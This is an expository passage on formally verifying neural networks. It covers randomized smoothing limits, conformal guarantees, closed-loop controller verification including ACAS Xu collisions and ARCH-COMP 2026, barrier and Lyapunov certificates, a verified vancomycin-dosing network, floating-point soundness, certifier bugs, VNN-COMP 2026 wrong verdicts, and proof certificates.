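Lei and colleagues timed several methods on a newer processor. The diffusion denoiser took almost four minutes per image with 10,000 samples, and the slowest method took 52 minutes. Their combined network took six seconds for 10,000 samples and certified 62.6% of images at radius 0.5. A deeper version with more samples took 1 minute 41 seconds and reached the 64.0% in the table.

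Lin and colleagues avoid most runs of the network by approximating it with a linear function near the image. They estimate p by sampling from a simpler distribution that approximates the network's answers under noise. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, this was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing. They present the certificates as formally valid, but their confidence bound accounts only for sampling from the simpler distribution, so a certificate is valid only if the approximation does not overstate p.

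Another approach needs no sampling. If a network's output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs, then K is a *Lipschitz bound*, and dividing the margin by K gives a certified radius. But multiplying the bounds of many layers usually makes K far too large. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep K at 1 by building the network from operations that never increase distances, with weight matrices that preserve lengths exactly. They trained versions with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. These certificates are deterministic but require a specially designed network, whereas smoothing works with any classifier.

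### Small changes to every pixel

A Euclidean radius guarantees little against changes that affect every pixel. If each of d colour values changes by ε, the total change has length ε√d. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. A certificate with radius R therefore covers changes of this kind only up to about ε = R/388.

For R = 0.5 this is a third of one step on the 256-level scale, so a certificate at that radius does not cover a change of one step in every value, which would require a radius of 1.52. Covering a change of 8/255 in every value, a common limit in certified training, would require a radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 samples agreed, σ would have to be at least 3.2 to reach that radius, more than three times the range from black to white.

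A better calculation from p alone cannot remove this limit for Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every change longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p for which g gives a different answer. Altering every value by slightly more than R/√d makes a change longer than R.

High resolution is only part of the problem, because larger images tolerate more noise. Suppose we enlarge a 56 × 56 image to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel in a 4 × 4 block. Averaging each block divides the noise's standard deviation by four, so σ and R can be four times as large. But √d also grows by a factor of four, so the pixel-wise radius stays the same.

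On small images, a Euclidean radius shrinks less when converted to a pixel-wise one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers a pixel-wise radius of 2/255. At 0.5, Carlini and colleagues' best system had a certified accuracy of 65.5% and a standard accuracy of 91.2%. The CNN-7 from VNN-COMP 2026 had almost the same certified accuracy at 2/255, but its standard accuracy was about eight points lower. The comparison favours smoothing in some respects, since its classifier was trained on a larger image collection and each certificate took 100,000 runs of two large networks. At 8/255, certified training does better. Smoothing would need a Euclidean radius of 1.74, and its certified accuracy had already fallen to 35.5% at 1.0, about what CNN-7 achieved at 8/255.

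### Conformal methods: a guarantee for the next random input

NNV and n2v, two verifiers from Vanderbilt University, also offer a sampling method based on *conformal prediction*. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, NNV's developers say that this method scales better to large networks and inputs than their other methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees. These guarantees differ in kind from those of smoothing.

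Suppose we return to the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and draw 99 inputs at random from the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1]. The largest of the 99 outputs is 1.96, and we then draw one more input in the same way. Before anyone looks at the outputs, each of the 100 draws is equally likely to give the largest one, so the probability that the new output exceeds the other 99 is at most 1%. Like the smoothing argument, this one works for any network.

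However, the specification y ≤ 1.96 is false, because the input (1, 0) gives y = 2. A random draw rarely lands near that point, but an attacker can choose it. The 1% is also an average over repetitions of the whole experiment, including the first 99 draws. If the largest output from those draws had been 1.8, about 5% of all inputs would give a larger output.

In smoothing, the program adds random noise to the image, and a correct certificate covers every image within the radius. A conformal method instead treats the input as random, so its guarantee applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the first samples. This is useful when that distribution matches actual use, for example when it describes ordinary sensor noise, and when occasional failures are acceptable. Engineers make a similar assumption when they use a series of passed tests to bound the failure rate.

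In tests of local robustness, random draws from the box around an image add only faint noise to it. This noise seldom changes a classifier's answer, even when a gradient attack finds a counterexample in the same box.

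## Neural controllers in a physical system

Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 ACAS Xu networks checked, so none of them outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) nevertheless found encounters in which these networks steer an aircraft into a collision. They analysed the *closed loop*, meaning the networks together with the two aircraft. Every second, a network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, and the turn changes the distance and angles that the next network receives.

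### Searching backwards from a collision

A collision here means a "near mid-air collision", with the aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system does not yet give advice. The question is whether any flight that starts this way can end in a collision.

Bak and Tran search backwards:

1. Divide all collision states into small boxes of position, heading and speed. Their first, coarse grid had 1,267,200 boxes, counting each possible last advisory separately.
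2. For one box, calculate all the states from which the aircraft could have arrived there in one second. Between advisories the turn rate is constant, so the motion can be reversed exactly.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which a network would really have issued the advisory in question.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no flight ends in that box. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in one of them, the search has found a complete flight from a normal start to a collision.

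The third step requires the networks' outputs for infinitely many states. Bak and Tran round the state to a grid before it enters the network, so one run of the network gives the output for every state in a grid cell. This works for any architecture, but only when the state consists of few numbers. Rounding also changes the system, so they replay each collision they find on the original networks without rounding. If the collision doesn't occur there, they refine the grid and search again.

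The flight model assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors are perfect. A collision under these conditions is strong evidence of a defect, because a slow pilot or a noisy sensor can't have caused it. A proof of safety under the same conditions would be weaker evidence of safety in real flight. The model also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at more than 1,000 feet per second can pass through the danger zone between checks.

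The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks produced collisions too. In one of these encounters, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and its direction θ jumps from −π to π, so one of the network's inputs crosses its entire range although almost nothing has physically changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

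The proof of property 3 still holds, but it rules out only one advisory in a small set of situations. Proving more properties of single outputs would help only if those properties together implied safe separation.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks again produced a collision. The proof does not cover the original networks at any speed, but it would apply to the installed controller if a manufacturer included the rounding step.

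Simulation would probably have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran also simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. When both aircraft stayed at the same height, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When they started at different heights, 100 batches contained about seven collisions in total, so a team that ran one batch would most likely have found none. These rates do not measure the risk in real traffic, because Bak and Tran drew the encounters evenly from all possible speeds and angles, and the networks are an early prototype.

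### Calculating forwards from the start

Most closed-loop verifiers work in the other direction:

1. Enclose all starting states in a set, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state that the system can reach by the time the network next acts.
4. Take this enclosure as the new starting set and repeat until the time limit.

If no enclosure touches an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the time limit. This is hard to show because each round carries over the excess from the round before.

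Suppose a system's state is a single number x, the signed distance from a target. At each step, a network computes u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), and the state becomes x + u/2. The network's output always equals −x, so x halves at every step. If x starts anywhere in [−1, 1], its true range after one step is [−0.5, 0.5], but interval arithmetic bounds u by [−1, 1] and the new state by [−1.5, 1.5]. The computed interval grows by half at every step. After ten steps, it extends to about 58 on either side of the target, while the true states are all within 0.001 of it.

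Linear bounds give a much tighter enclosure here. With a slope of ½ for both lower lines, u lies between −x − ½ and −x + ½, so the new state lies between x/2 − ¼ and x/2 + ¼, which is within [−0.75, 0.75]. The enclosure shrinks by a quarter every round, to about [−0.06, 0.06] after ten rounds. Interval arithmetic loses the information that the network pushes x back towards the target, so it cannot rule out instability in a system that is stable.

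### ARCH-COMP 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP comparison has a category for neural controllers in physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four programs that worked on 12 control problems. Five programs had tried the same problems the year before (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*), and the four that returned settled essentially the same cases again. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, which makes them far smaller than the image classifiers that verifiers handle in isolation.

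The table shows a selection of the results with computing times. The fourth program, immrax, reported results for only five of the problems.

| System and requirement | State variables | Simulated time | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance | 6 | 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 6 s | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
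| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | undecided |
| Double pendulum stays within limits | 4 | 1 s | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Drone reaches and holds a height | 12 | 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Airplane stays within limits | 12 | 2 s | violated | violated | violated |
| Cart balances a pole | 4 | 10 s | proved for fewer starting states | undecided | – |
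| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit | 4 | 40 s | undecided | – | undecided |

The number of state variables does not predict how difficult a proof will be. The cart has four, but its controller acts 50 times a second, so a proof over ten seconds needs 500 rounds. In the spacecraft problem, simulated flights stay under control, but CORA's enclosure grows until it is useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the problem's nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other craft.

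Smaller starting sets keep the error down. CROWN-Reach divided the drone's starting states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour to process them all. JuliaReach could prove the drone's property only after reducing the range of each of six starting variables to a hundredth of its original width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. Training on whole sets of states also helps. CORA verified the robot controller trained this way about 180 times as fast as the one trained on single states. Certified training has a similar effect on image classifiers.

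None of the successful proofs covers more than 20 seconds of simulated time. That may be enough for a car's emergency braking, but not for a heating system or an aircraft that flies for hours.

### One network, two verdicts

A verdict can also depend on how the system around the network is modelled. In one problem, a controller must bring a single pendulum within a given range of angles in half a second and keep it there until the end of the first second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does, using a model in which, as in the original problem, the network acts every 0.05 seconds and its output stays constant in between. The immrax team instead assumed that the network reacts continuously, and found a starting state from which the pendulum in that model arrives too late. Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different systems.

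In a problem about vertical collision avoidance, the result also depends on the pilot. Each advisory leaves the pilot a choice of accelerations, and the full specification requires safety for all of them. The three programs that attempted the problem simplified it by assuming that the pilot chooses by a fixed rule. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst.

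### Proofs for unlimited time

A *certificate* is a function that assigns a number to every state. It avoids the accumulation of errors because it requires analysing only a single step. F(x) denotes the state one step after x, taking the network's action into account.

A *barrier function* B separates the states that the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
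- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(F(x)) ≤ 0.

The system starts with B at or below zero, and by the third condition no step can raise B above zero, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. In the example above, let the unsafe states be those at a distance of 2 or more from the target, and let B(x) = |x| − 1. The third condition then requires that every x in [−1, 1] leads to a new state in [−1, 1]. The linear bounds gave [−0.75, 0.75], which is wider than the true range but still within [−1, 1], so this one calculation proves safety for all time.

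A *Lyapunov function* V proves that the system settles at a target state, here x = 0. Its conditions are

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0, and V(F(x)) < V(x) for x ≠ 0.

V is like a measure of remaining energy that falls at every step. In the example, V(x) = |x| works because each step halves it. For most real systems, the conditions hold only in some region around the target. The guarantee then covers the states with V(x) ≤ c, provided they all lie inside that region. In continuous time, the last condition becomes that V's rate of change along the motion must be negative.

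For complicated systems, people rarely find such functions by hand, so they train a network to serve as one. Even |x| is a small network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual loop. A learner fits a candidate certificate to sampled states, and a verifier searches for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and the learner fits a new candidate. The learner doesn't need to be trusted, because any certificate that satisfies the conditions is valid. But the loop may never finish, even if a certificate exists.

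If the equations of motion are piecewise linear, or a network approximates them, the controller, the motion and the certificate can form a single ReLU network, and an ordinary verifier can check the certificate's conditions on it. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP works this way. It covers nine control tasks, each with two certificates, one of which is fine-tuned. The combined networks have about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), the paper that introduced cersyve, reports training and verifying certificates for all nine tasks.

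LSNC-ReLU, the VNN-COMP benchmark on drone stability, uses Lyapunov functions. Ladner and colleagues list its size as 275 parameters and six state variables. Each problem covers the set of states where the Lyapunov function V lies between two randomly chosen values, so a full stability proof needs enough of these sets to cover the whole region. The benchmark models the drone's motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the real equations, and one of the cersyve tasks, a robot dog, also uses a learned model of motion. Proofs about these systems hold for the learned model, and carry over to the real machine only if someone bounds the approximation error and the certificate leaves enough margin for it.

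The small sizes reflect the present state of the method. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, consider certificates attractive for tasks such as temperature regulation but describe constructing them for large nonlinear networks as an active research challenge. Two recent proposals offer less than a full proof. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks the conditions while the system runs, and only for the states within a short lookahead. This makes each problem smaller, but a check can fail during operation, so the system must have a safe alternative ready. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) learns certificates from data and bounds the probability that they fail. This guarantee is closer to that of conformal methods than to a proof.

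### Replacing the camera in an aircraft-taxiing system

The controllers discussed so far take a few measured numbers as input. When the input comes from a camera, the loop includes a step that nobody has an equation for, which is how the aircraft's position determines the pixels of the image. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz and colleagues analyzed a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. They replaced the camera with a generative model that produces the image for a given position.

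Ladner and colleagues describe the combined network as having four inputs. Two are the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading error. The other two, which range from −0.8 to 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings. With so few inputs, a verifier can again split the input ranges. In the VNN-COMP benchmark built on this network, verifiers check whether a simple linear formula plus a margin of error encloses the controller's output within each resulting region. If so, a closed-loop analysis can use the formulas in place of the network.

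If such an analysis proves that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, the proof covers every run in which the generator can produce each image from the aircraft's true position and heading. As in the benchmark with generated views from a car, the proof does not cover images that the generator cannot produce.

Strictly speaking, the proof leaves out almost every real image, because the generator can vary its pictures in only four independent ways, whereas sensor noise changes each pixel separately. The proof is therefore useful only if the controller's steering is nearly the same for a real image and the most similar generated one. Engineers can test this on recorded images, but then the safety argument rests partly on tests. They could also try to prove local robustness around the generated images, but that brings back the large number of inputs that the generator was meant to remove.

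### Vancomycert: a drug-dosing network

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) combines a proof about a network with a separate proof about the system it controls. The network sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's current concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs.

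The patient model is a formula for the concentration that a dose D causes after t hours:

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which the body removes it, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration rises to a single peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. For example, with kₐ = 1 and kₑ = 0.1 per hour, the concentration peaks after 2.6 hours at 77% of D/V.

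Because the formula is proportional to D, the peak is m · D, where the number m depends only on the patient. This makes it possible to state a linear property of the network:

c + m · dose(c) ≤ L for every current concentration c from 0 to L,

where L is the highest safe concentration. If L is 20 units and the patient is at 12, the next dose may add at most 8 at its peak. The verifier Marabou checks this property for the given patient's values and all allowed temperatures, cell counts, ages and weights.

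The rest of the argument is a proof in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. When a new dose is due, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined concentration can only fall from its current value c. The new dose adds at most m · dose(c), and the total stays at or below L until the next dose. The same argument applies at each later dose, so by induction the limit holds for any number of doses. The Rocq proof therefore covers the difficult mathematics of exponentials and unlimited time, and the network verifier only has to check a property of single outputs.

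In this case, a proof shows that a property of single outputs implies safety over time. Sirman and colleagues describe a related method, VerSAILLE, which derives a specification for the network from a set of control actions already proved safe. Others have applied it to aircraft collision avoidance.

The guarantee for the patient depends on these assumptions:

- The body acts as one well-mixed volume, with absorption and removal rates that are known for this patient and do not change.
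- The measured concentration is exact.
- The patient gets every dose as computed and at regular intervals, which are at least as long as the time to the peak.
- The patient is 18 to 89 years old, weighs 50 to 100 kilograms, and has a temperature between 36.5 and 40 °C and a white blood cell count between 7,500 and 20,000 per microlitre.
- Doses below a small threshold count as zero. The specification needs this exception when the concentration is already within 1% of the limit.
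- Marabou's verdict is correct, since Rocq accepts it without checking it.

Some of these assumptions are doubtful for the patients who most need protection. The kidneys remove vancomycin, so kidney damage lowers kₑ during treatment, and a severe infection can raise body temperature above 40 °C. The theorem as printed also has a gap. Drug already in the blood at the start influences the first dose, but the theorem bounds only the total from later doses. The gap looks easy to close, because the same induction works if the total includes the earlier drug and the amount of that drug only declines.

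The property does not require the treatment to work, either. A network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats patients, because they only wanted to show that a trained network can meet the specification.

Their formula also describes a drug that the patient swallows, but hospitals give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it. With a drip, the concentration also rises to one peak and then falls, so the proof could probably be adapted, but it would need a different patient model.

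## Rounding errors and verifier bugs: when a proof does not hold for the network that runs

In the vancomycin project, Rocq checked every step of the safety argument except the result from the verifier Marabou, which the argument assumed was correct. Most proofs about networks depend on a verifier in this way, and verifiers can have bugs. The proofs also treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but the network that runs computes with rounded numbers, so a property proved for the formula can be false for the running network.

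### Rounded numbers and the order of addition

Networks commonly compute in 32-bit *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 10⁸, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. This gives

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

Unlike real arithmetic, floating-point arithmetic rounds each intermediate result, so the order of additions can change the sum. A neuron may add thousands of terms, and a graphics processor divides such a sum among many parallel units. The order in which it combines the partial sums depends on the hardware, the software library and sometimes timing. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines, or in two runs on the same machine.

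### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the outputs the network would produce in real arithmetic. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, given its number format, hardware and every order in which it might add numbers. A verifier that computes in exact arithmetic is only theoretically sound, because it analyses the network's mathematical formula and leaves out the rounding in the deployed network.

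The usual protection against rounding errors inside a verifier is *outward rounding*, which means rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up when they fall between two representable numbers. For (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸, the first step gives the interval [10⁸, 10⁸ + 8] and the second gives [0, 8], which contains both the real result, 1, and the rounded one, 0. For (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1, no step needs rounding, and the interval is [1, 1]. A verifier that adds in this second order proves that the sum is exactly 1, which is correct for real numbers, but a machine that adds in the first order outputs 0.

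Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic bounds the rounded result if the order of addition that makes it smallest or largest is known. That order is hard to find because even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways. They conclude that practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness. In their experiments, every verifier they tested could be made to give a wrong result about a deployed network.

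Outward rounding can also limit the choice of hardware. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim it is floating-point sound on ordinary processors but make no such claim for the graphics processors it uses for large networks. PyRAT ran without a graphics processor in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and with one in 2026.

One way around the problem is to run the deployed network in *fixed-point* arithmetic, where every number is a whole multiple of one small unit. Sums then come out the same in any order unless they exceed the largest number the format can hold. Szász and colleagues mention this as a route to practically sound verification. With floating-point numbers, anyone who relies on outward rounding has to trust that the deployed network adds in the order and format the verifier assumed.

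### A certifier that computed a sensitivity of zero

Rounding can also spoil the certifying program's own calculations. A *Lipschitz certifier* computes a Lipschitz bound K on how fast the margin between two classes can change, and certifies an answer as robust at radius ε if the margin exceeds K · ε. This check is far simpler than branch and bound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, nevertheless found three flaws in an earlier certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues:

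- A programming error could make K far too small for networks with small weights. For one such network, the certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 digit images were correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
- The certifier accepted any output in which all classes had the same score. The margin is then zero, so the slightest change can decide the class.
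- Rounding could make K exactly zero for networks with very tiny weights.

A network with one input shows how the third flaw can arise. Let the scores of the two classes be wx and 0, with w = 10⁻²³. At x = 1, the first class leads by a margin of 10⁻²³. This margin shrinks by w for each unit that x decreases, so K = 10⁻²³, and the answer cannot change until x has moved a distance of 1, to zero.

Suppose the certifier computes K in 32-bit arithmetic as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The sum has only one term, 10⁻⁴⁶, which rounds to zero because the smallest positive number in the format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. K therefore becomes 0, and the check 10⁻²³ > 0 · ε succeeds for every ε. The certifier then certifies the answer as robust at a distance of 1,000, although x = −1 already belongs to the other class.

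Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against its specification. The program computes with exact fractions, so it stores 10⁻⁴⁶ without rounding, and its K can never be below the true value. Writing the proof also exposed a weakness in the earlier method. Leino's program estimates each layer's sensitivity with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below and can therefore stop too low, even without rounding. The Dafny program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above.

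Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times the effort of writing it. Computing with exact fractions also becomes very slow for large weight matrices. Users still have to trust Dafny itself, and the guarantee again assumes that the network computes in real arithmetic.

### Rounding in the network itself

A Lipschitz certifier overestimates how sensitive a network is, and this overestimate might be large enough to cover the network's rounding errors too. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on three image classifiers that the Dafny program had certified. He looked for pairs of inputs that were within the certified distance of each other but that the network put in different classes when it ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

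Such pairs exist for all three networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, the radii were thousands of times larger, between about 0.0004 and 0.009. In 32-bit arithmetic, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificates at radii from 0.141 to 0.3, which are the radii for which people would use these networks.

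The result was different for weights that Murray had altered on purpose. The altered digit classifier was almost as accurate as the original, and the Dafny program certified 9,549 of its 10,000 test images. The attack refuted 24 of these certificates. For an altered CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. These numbers are lower bounds, since an attack can miss counterexamples. Rounding therefore poses little risk at ordinary radii to a company that trained its own 32-bit network, but someone who downloads weights from a stranger cannot rely on a certificate that doesn't account for rounding.

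A larger K would not solve the problem. Rounding can move an output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so no multiple of their distance bounds the change. Murray instead computes a separate bound on the rounding error that holds for every input within ε. Call this bound D. The computed margin of the original image may be too high by D, and that of the altered image too low by D, so in simplified form the check becomes

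margin > K · ε + 2D.

With a margin of 0.5, K = 1 and ε = 0.3, the certificate still holds if D is below 0.1. The method must also show that no number in the computation grows too large for the format, because the error bounds do not hold after an overflow.

The stricter check certifies fewer images, but Murray found the loss small for every network except the one for CIFAR-10. For that network, he recovered most of the lost certificates by also running it in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and using the measurements to tighten D. Certification still takes only milliseconds per image. GPUPoly, part of an older verifier called ERAN that also accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks because its cruder bounds allowed for so much error.

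Murray proved the theory in Rocq, taking some standard facts about matrices as axioms. The certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct. He used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop both. Rocq checks each step of a proof no matter who wrote it, so the remaining risk in the Rocq proof is a definition or theorem that does not mean what it should. Murray audited those himself. The Python code has no comparable check. The hardware must also behave as the theory assumes, including by rounding the result of each operation to the nearest representable number.

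### Wrong verdicts in VNN-COMP 2026

General verifiers are much larger programs than a Lipschitz certifier, and developers mostly look for bugs in them by testing on problems with known answers. For the SAT ReLU benchmark, Edoardo Manino generated 50 logical formulas with a solution and 50 without, each with up to 100 variables, and turned them into networks much as in the proof of NP-completeness. A network violates its property exactly when its formula has a solution. SoundnessBench, which includes hidden counterexamples, had 60 problems in 2026.

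The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. For the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], the specification y ≤ 2 is true. The input (1.00005, 0) gives y = 2.0001 but lies just outside the allowed square. Earlier competitions tolerated small violations of this kind, so one program could get credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. In 2026 the input must lie within the specified limits, with no tolerance, and the organisers compute its output with one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime.

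The organisers still allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the output. A program that reports the input (1, 0), where y is exactly 2, would earn full points, but they would not use its answer to penalise another program for its proof. Since ONNX Runtime rounds, its result on such a borderline case can differ from the exact result in real arithmetic.

Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong verdict in the regular track. The last column lists the benchmarks where most or all of a program's errors occurred.

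| Program | Accepted proofs | Accepted counterexamples | Wrong verdicts | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | 54 on safeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | all on SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 | both on generated car views |
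| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

SuperSimple, CORA and α,β-CROWN made all their recorded errors on the two benchmarks with known answers, which contain fewer than 5% of the problems.

The totals combine two errors with different consequences. An *invalid counterexample* is a false alarm, in which a program reports a violation without supplying an input that breaks the specification. In a *false proof*, the program declares a violated property safe, and the error may go unnoticed until the network fails.

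Agate's errors seem to be mostly false alarms. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples. This fits the results on safeNLP, where 662 properties are violated and Agate gave 661 wrong verdicts. At least two of ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu must also be false alarms. Three other verifiers agree that 47 of the ACAS Xu properties are violated, and ACT correctly refuted 46 of them, so at most one of its errors can concern a violated property. The others concern properties that hold, where the only possible error is to report a violation.

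The totals do not show which of the two mistakes NeuralSAT made. It proved 390 of the 418 safeNLP properties that hold, so at least 58 of its 86 errors concern violated properties, and on those it could have made either mistake.

A false proof also goes unpenalized if no other program refutes it. SobolBox only samples inputs and cannot prove anything, yet 204 of its "unsat" verdicts counted as proofs. On the generated car views, it received credit for nine, one more than any other program. Its guesses are probably right most of the time on problems with few inputs, but these results show that a low number of penalties is weak evidence of soundness.

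The same doubt applies to ACT's 200 proofs for vision transformers. The benchmark's proposers removed the images for which a strong attack found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers directly where they exist, so that a false proof would be penalized even if every other program missed the counterexample.

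### Proofs that a small program can check

Such tests run a verifier on problems other than the user's own. A *proof certificate* lets the user check a particular verdict without trusting the verifier. Omri Isac and colleagues added such certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

For a network of ReLUs, the proof consists of cases in which every constraint is linear. Take the specification y ≤ 3 and the case where both ReLUs of the small network are active. A counterexample would have to satisfy

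y = 2x₁, x₁ ≤ 1 and y > 3.

Multiplying the second constraint by 2 and combining it with the first gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts the third. The certificate for this case only needs to record which constraints to combine and the multipliers to use. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution. Finding them may take a long search, but a program can check them by multiplying and adding exact fractions.

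The full certificate is a tree. Each branching point records which ReLU the verifier split on, and each leaf gives the multipliers for one case. The checker confirms that every split covers both the active and the inactive phase, then repeats the arithmetic at each leaf. The checker does not need the verifier's search strategies or optimisations, so it can be short enough for people to inspect or verify formally.

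The main drawback of certificates is their size. A certificate for the 1.5 million splits in Reluplex's proofs of property 1 would have more than 1.5 million end points. Isac and colleagues nevertheless report that, on ACAS Xu, Marabou could produce certificates in almost all cases with little extra computing time. VNN-COMP doesn't require certificates yet, though Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal.

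A certificate lets the user check Marabou's result without trusting its search, but the user has to trust the checker and the translation of the network and specification into constraints. In the vancomycin project, a checker verified in Rocq could in principle have removed the need to assume that Marabou was right. The proof would still have assumed real arithmetic, so it would not have covered rounding in the dosing network.

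### One definition of the network in Lean

Even a correct certificate applies only to the network that the verifier read. Engineers usually write and train a network in PyTorch, a Python library, and then export it to another format, ONNX, for the verifier. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two versions can differ. The export may record only the operations from one run and miss a branch that the program takes on other inputs. Two programs may also handle the edges of an image or prepare the input differently.

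Suppose the exported file includes a step that divides pixel values by 255, so its inputs run from 0 to 255. A user who thinks the inputs run from 0 to 1 might set ε = 1/255 in the specification, intending to cover changes of up to one brightness step. The proof would then cover changes of only up to 1/255 of a step. It would be correct, but it would establish almost none of the robustness the user wanted.

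TorchLean avoids the export by defining the network once, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The same definition works with different kinds of numbers. With real numbers, it is the mathematical function that theorems describe; with 32-bit numbers, it is a program that runs; and with intervals or linear bounds, it is the input to a verification method. The size of each array is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network before it runs if its layers do not fit together.

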